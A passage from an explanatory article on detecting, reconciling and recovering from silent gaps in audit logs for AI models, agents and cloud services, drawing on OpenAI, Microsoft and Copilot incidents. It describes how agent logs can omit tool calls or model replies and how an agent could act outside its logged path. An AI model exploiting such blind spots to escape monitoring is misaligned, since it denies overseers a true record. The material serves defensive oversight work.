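The backfill could show that someone had created a key, but not who, because the "actor" field existed nowhere else. That field identifies the person or key behind a change and the internet address it came from. For six types of update, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If someone raised a rate limit from 100 to 10,000 on Monday and someone else set it back to 100 on Wednesday, the rebuilt log would show only Wednesday's change, with no record of the two days at 10,000.

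OpenAI has since started recording an error measurement when a write fails and monitoring each event type for unexpected drops. It is also adding the actor's details to its main database so that a future backfill could recover them.

### When a halt rule has no error to act on

A rule that halts a service when it cannot write a record might have stopped OpenAI's faulty service in November, but only if the error had reached the code that decides whether to continue.

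Microsoft lost cloud security logs in September 2024 even though the program that collected them on each machine kept saving records to a local cache. According to Microsoft's review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, engineers introduced a bug when they changed the log collection service to fix another problem. The bug caused the part of the program that uploaded records to gradually freeze. A restart got it working again, and it sent whatever was in the cache. If the cache filled up before a restart, the program overwrote the oldest records, and nobody could recover them.

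A service that halted only on write errors would have kept running throughout, because the local writes succeeded. Operators who rely on a spool should therefore also monitor the age of the oldest record that the main sink has not yet accepted. If that age keeps rising, uploads have stalled.

A record can also arrive on time but be incomplete. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a security researcher's August 2025 report that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes use a file's contents in an answer while the audit entry left out the file's name. Because an entry still existed, checking for write errors or counting entries would not have revealed the gap.

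A safer design lets the service run only while regular tests show that logging works. For example, a separate monitoring program could allow the lender's model to decide applications for five minutes at a time, renewing the permission only after finding a new test record in the main store. If logging or the monitoring program failed, the permission would expire after at most about 83 more decisions. However, a fault in the monitoring program alone would also stop the lender's model, and the design detects only losses that affect the test records.

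### Ways to notice that records have stopped

Monitoring the logging component usually takes several methods because each one misses some kinds of record loss. ISO/IEC's draft standard on AI logging also covers this monitoring.

A heartbeat is a record that a service writes at fixed intervals, even when it is idle. An alarm sounds if heartbeats stop reaching the main sink, so staff can tell a quiet service from a broken log. The alarm should not depend on an error message, because the same fault may block both the message and the heartbeat. Heartbeats sent through the normal upload path would probably have exposed Microsoft's frozen uploads within minutes. At OpenAI, they would have helped only if each new service had sent its own. Heartbeats are also poor at revealing partial losses, since they may get through while other records disappear.

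Test records cover more of the pipeline. A tester performs a harmless action and then looks for the record in storage. Datadog Security Labs used this method to find the gaps in Microsoft's platform for building AI agents. Its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for late records, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. Four types of event were missing. Logging failed again for two of them after Microsoft's repair, so a single successful test is weak evidence that logging will keep working.

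Covering all 18 of OpenAI's affected event types would take 18 different test actions. Each test should also check the record's contents, such as who acted and which file they opened. Even then, test records are slow to reveal small random losses. If a pipeline loses 1% of its records at random, hourly tests have only a 21% chance of catching the fault within a day.

Sequence numbers are better at revealing scattered losses. The service numbers its records as it creates them, so if record 5,085 follows record 5,001, 83 records are missing. But an action that never received a number leaves no gap, and a loss at the end can't be detected until another record arrives. A service that restarts its count after a crash can also hide a loss. For agents, Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a task, because an auditor may otherwise be unable to tell whether an approval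 step didn't happen or just wasn't recorded. The end marker could also include the number of tool calls the agent made.

An alert on falling volume needs no change to the records, but it should count each event type separately. Suppose a customer's log receives 10,000 events a day, of which five are deletions of API keys. Losing all five would reduce the total by only 0.05%, which nobody would notice, but an alert on deletions alone could sound after one empty day. If deletions happen at random, a day with none will occur by chance about once in 150 days, so false alarms would be rare. For an event that happens once a week on average, three empty weeks in a row will occur by chance about 5% of the time, so test records are a much faster way to detect losses of such rare events.

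Volume alerts can also miss losses that grow with traffic. In *TA-MS-AAD Signin logs missing*, a post on a user forum for the log database Splunk, KendallW compared the sign-ins visible in Microsoft's Entra ID with those that reached Splunk. In the first hour, 3,265 of 3,305 had arrived, but in the tenth hour, 88,607 of 145,503 had. Splunk's hourly count had risen 27-fold, so an alert on falling volume would not have fired, even though 39% of that hour's sign-ins were missing.

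### Reconciling the lender's log with an independent count

KendallW found the loss by reconciliation, which compares the log with a count from another source. The result can be expressed as a coverage ratio, for which Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, gives this formula:

C = M / N

- N is the number of events that should have a record.
- M is the number of those events with at least one valid record.

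N must come at least partly from a source outside the log. Otherwise, missing records would be left out of both numbers and coverage would always look perfect.

The lender can take N from its lending database, which gives each application a number before the model scores it. Suppose one morning's figures look like this:

| Hour | Applications scored | Log entries | Applications with an entry | Missing | Coverage |
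|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00–10:00 | 1,012 | 1,012 | 1,012 | 0 | 100% |
| 10:00–11:00 | 987 | 904 | 904 | 83 | 91.6% |
| 11:00–12:00 | 1,004 | 1,004 | 996 | 8 | 99.2% |
| Total | 3,003 | 2,920 | 2,912 | 91 | 97.0% |

Comparing totals would reveal the 83 records missing after 10:00 but not the eight missing after 11:00. In that hour, the collector lost eight records and wrote eight others twice, so the totals agreed. The lender can find this fault only by matching application numbers.

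It should also check in the other direction for log entries that match no application. These could be false records, or real decisions made outside the normal process. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a hypothetical example of an agent whose log shows three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the record, or a person may have used the same account. Reconciliation reveals the discrepancy, but to explain it, staff need another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway.

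Late records can cause false alarms, so the lender could run a quick comparison every hour and a final one the next day. The agent platform generates 7.2 million events an hour, and even 99.9% coverage would leave 7,200 of them without a record. If all of those were payments, the overall ratio would hide a serious failure, so the platform should calculate coverage separately for each event type.

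Billing can provide the independent count only if the bills do not depend on the log. During Microsoft's 2024 incident, records from its digital software-signing service went missing between 8 and 27 September, so Microsoft underbilled customers, according to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*. A customer who compared those bills with the log might have missed the gap, because both counts were too low. A count from the customer's own signing software would have been a better check.

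Even 100% coverage does not prove that a log is complete. If somebody used the lender's model without entering the application in the database, the decision would be missing from both sources.

### Why a hash chain cannot reveal an event nobody recorded

Operators sometimes cite tamper protection as proof that a log is complete. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record contains a short code computed from the previous one. If someone alters record 500, the code stored in record 501 no longer matches. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a log with this and related protections exposed every edit, deletion and reordering.

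If the service makes a payment after record 500 and never records it, the next event becomes record 501 and the chain stays intact. Jing observes that research on audit logs is about how to make them immutable, and instead tests whether a log stays complete under load.

*Hearsay* tested a hash chain on a coding agent's log, which was kept by the software around the model. In 14 runs, the researchers made the software leave out a model reply, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28 faults.

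The researchers also found omissions they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs. The agent had not carried out the rejected calls, but an auditor would not know that the model had tried to make them.

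Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second record. The researchers altered 115 logs in one place each and asked people to spot the changes. A majority of three readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. In a later test on new logs, automatic comparison with the outside log found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

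That outside log works only if the agent cannot bypass it and the agent's operator keeps it honestly. The model provider's records can help check the operator. In *Hearsay*, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs matched the outside log exactly. An operator that uses another company's model may therefore already have an independent record of what passed between the agent and the model, but it would still need a separate record of what the agent's tools did.

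An incomplete log can still prove that an agent broke a rule, because one genuine record of a violation is enough. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signatures and hash chains on the operator's own records can never establish that the agent always complied, because they are the same whether a violation was omitted or never happened.

### Finding the limits of the gap and saving other data

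Once staff discover a loss, they need to find out when it began. The gap starts after the last record known to be complete, which may be months before the alarm. If every day since the loss began has missing records, engineers can reconcile a day in the middle of the suspected period, then repeat this in whichever half contains the start. Seven checks are enough to find the first bad day among 110. If the fault was intermittent, they have to check every day.

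Different services can have gaps on different dates. For Microsoft's 2024 incident, Mitiga lists gaps from 8 to 20 September for one service, 14 to 29 September for another, and 5 September to 3 October for some security logs. A customer who checked only the first range would have trusted incomplete logs from the others.

The gap ends when test records arrive and reconciliation succeeds, which may happen after the repair. Microsoft began restarting the affected programs by 19 September, but some logs remained incomplete until October. Engineers should keep testing for several weeks, since a repaired fault can return, as one did on Microsoft's agent platform.

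Staff should save anything that could replace the missing records. They should suspend automatic deletion of database backups, gateway logs and cached data, and ask suppliers to do the same. Before restarting anything, engineers should check whether the collector keeps its queue only in memory, because a restart would then erase the queue. At Microsoft, by contrast, a restart uploaded the records in the local cache.

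### Rebuilding records without disguising them

Investigators of cyberattacks often have to work with incomplete logs. *SherAgent* (2026) divides the missing information into links between events, the things involved in those events, and details about those things. Analysts can sometimes infer a link from a file path in a command, or a detail about a device from older records, but a backfill should not present these inferences as original records.

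Each rebuilt record should therefore state:

- that it is a reconstruction, when somebody made it and who did so
- which source each field came from
- which fields are inferences
- which fields remain unknown

When staff can't establish who made a change, they should record the name as "unknown", which is more useful to an investigator than a plausible guess. An administrator who made the last nine changes to a customer's API keys probably made the tenth too, but if an intruder made it, the guess would hide the attack and blame the administrator.

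If the log has a hash chain, staff should add the rebuilt records at the end, with the date they were actually created and a separate field for when the event happened. Inserting them into the gap would mean rebuilding the chain, which an auditor could not distinguish from tampering.

The lender can recover more than OpenAI could because it still has the application data and can rerun its scoring model for the 91 missing decisions. If staff sometimes overrule the model, the lender also needs their notes or the letters sent to applicants to establish the final decisions.

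### Reviewing what happened during the gap

Staff should first review the actions that could do serious harm. If 40 of the lender's 91 missing decisions were rejections and each took ten minutes to review, one person could check all 40 in under seven hours.

A long silent failure can leave too many rejections to check individually. If the lender lost 17 days of records, as in the earlier example, and rejected 40% of its 408,000 applicants, checking all 163,200 rejections would take 27,200 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 50 hours. If reviewers found no wrong rejections in the sample, the lender could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rejections were wrong. But 1% is more than 1,600 people, so the lender should also review any applicant who complains and any group for which the model is known to be unreliable.

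On the agent platform, staff should check payments, deletions and changes to permissions first. A customer affected by OpenAI's gap could ask the owner of every current API key to confirm it, and could then delete any key that nobody claims. This would miss a key that someone created and deleted during the gap, so the customer should also search its own records, as OpenAI recommends.

If records arrive late, alarms need to be run again. Otherwise, attacks can go undetected even though the log that recorded them is complete. In May 2026, Microsoft delivered sign-in logs late to the security company Abnormal AI. No data was lost, but Abnormal AI's *Account Takeover* (2026) reports that engineers processed the affected period again to look for stolen accounts.

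Earlier investigations may also need review. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a gap from about February to November 2025 in the sign-in events that reached one of Microsoft's security products. Its advice includes reviewing investigations from that period and comparing them with sign-in data that survived elsewhere. An investigator who searched for a suspicious sign-in and found nothing may have been looking at an incomplete log.

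If the surviving evidence doesn't show whether an action broke a rule, the review should say so. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of an email that appears to lack a required approval, but the log that would contain the approval is lost. The auditor should call the question undecidable rather than report a violation, because the approval may have existed, and should report the lost log as a separate failure.

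### Telling customers and authorities

Customers need to know about a gap early because they may not keep their own logs for long. Mitiga, which sells long-term log storage, says organisations that use a standard security log system typically keep its data for no more than 30 to 90 days. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that Microsoft disclosed the nine-month gap three and a half months after fixing it. By then, some customers would already have deleted records they could have used to fill it.

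Microsoft's record on notifying customers is mixed, so the absence of a notice does not prove that a customer's logs are complete. According to Digitpatrox, Microsoft said in 2024 that it had told every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies with missing data that had received no notice. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the 2025 Copilot flaw "important" but reportedly chose not to notify customers after fixing it.

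A useful notice gives the start and end of the gap for each service, the event types and fields affected, what the operator can rebuild, and where customers can find other evidence. OpenAI's account includes much of this, but it gives only the month of the migration, not the exact start of the loss.

Whether the operator must also tell an authority depends on its sector and on what happened during the gap. Under the EU AI Act, missing records alone are probably not a serious incident, but discrimination that continued because an alarm had no data might be one. Lawyers should see the results of the review as they arrive, because the period for reporting may begin before the review ends. If an authority asks for the log, the operator should point out the gap and identify every rebuilt record.

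### Rehearsing the failure

Engineers can learn how long a loss would go unnoticed by causing one in a test system. Filling the disk is the obvious test, but real incidents suggest others:

1. Remove the logging setting from one service and leave the rest alone.
2. Let local writes succeed but block uploads.
3. Drop a single rare event type.
4. Keep every record but leave out one important field.
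5. Disable the alert, then stop the log.

For each fault, the engineers should measure how long it takes someone to notice and how many records are missing by then. If the platform had no spool, and the engineers noticed a total loss after 15 minutes and took as long as OpenAI did to repair it, the platform would lose about 18 million records. If they noticed only after a day, it would lose about 189 million.

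The rehearsal should include rebuilding missing records. Staff rebuilding a record for the first time may discover, as OpenAI did, that the name of the person who acted exists in only one place. If they discover this in a rehearsal, they can add a second source before they need it.

A test system may have different settings from the live service, so engineers should also test the live alarms. They can do this by discarding only heartbeats and test records, which should set off the alarms without losing a record of any real action.
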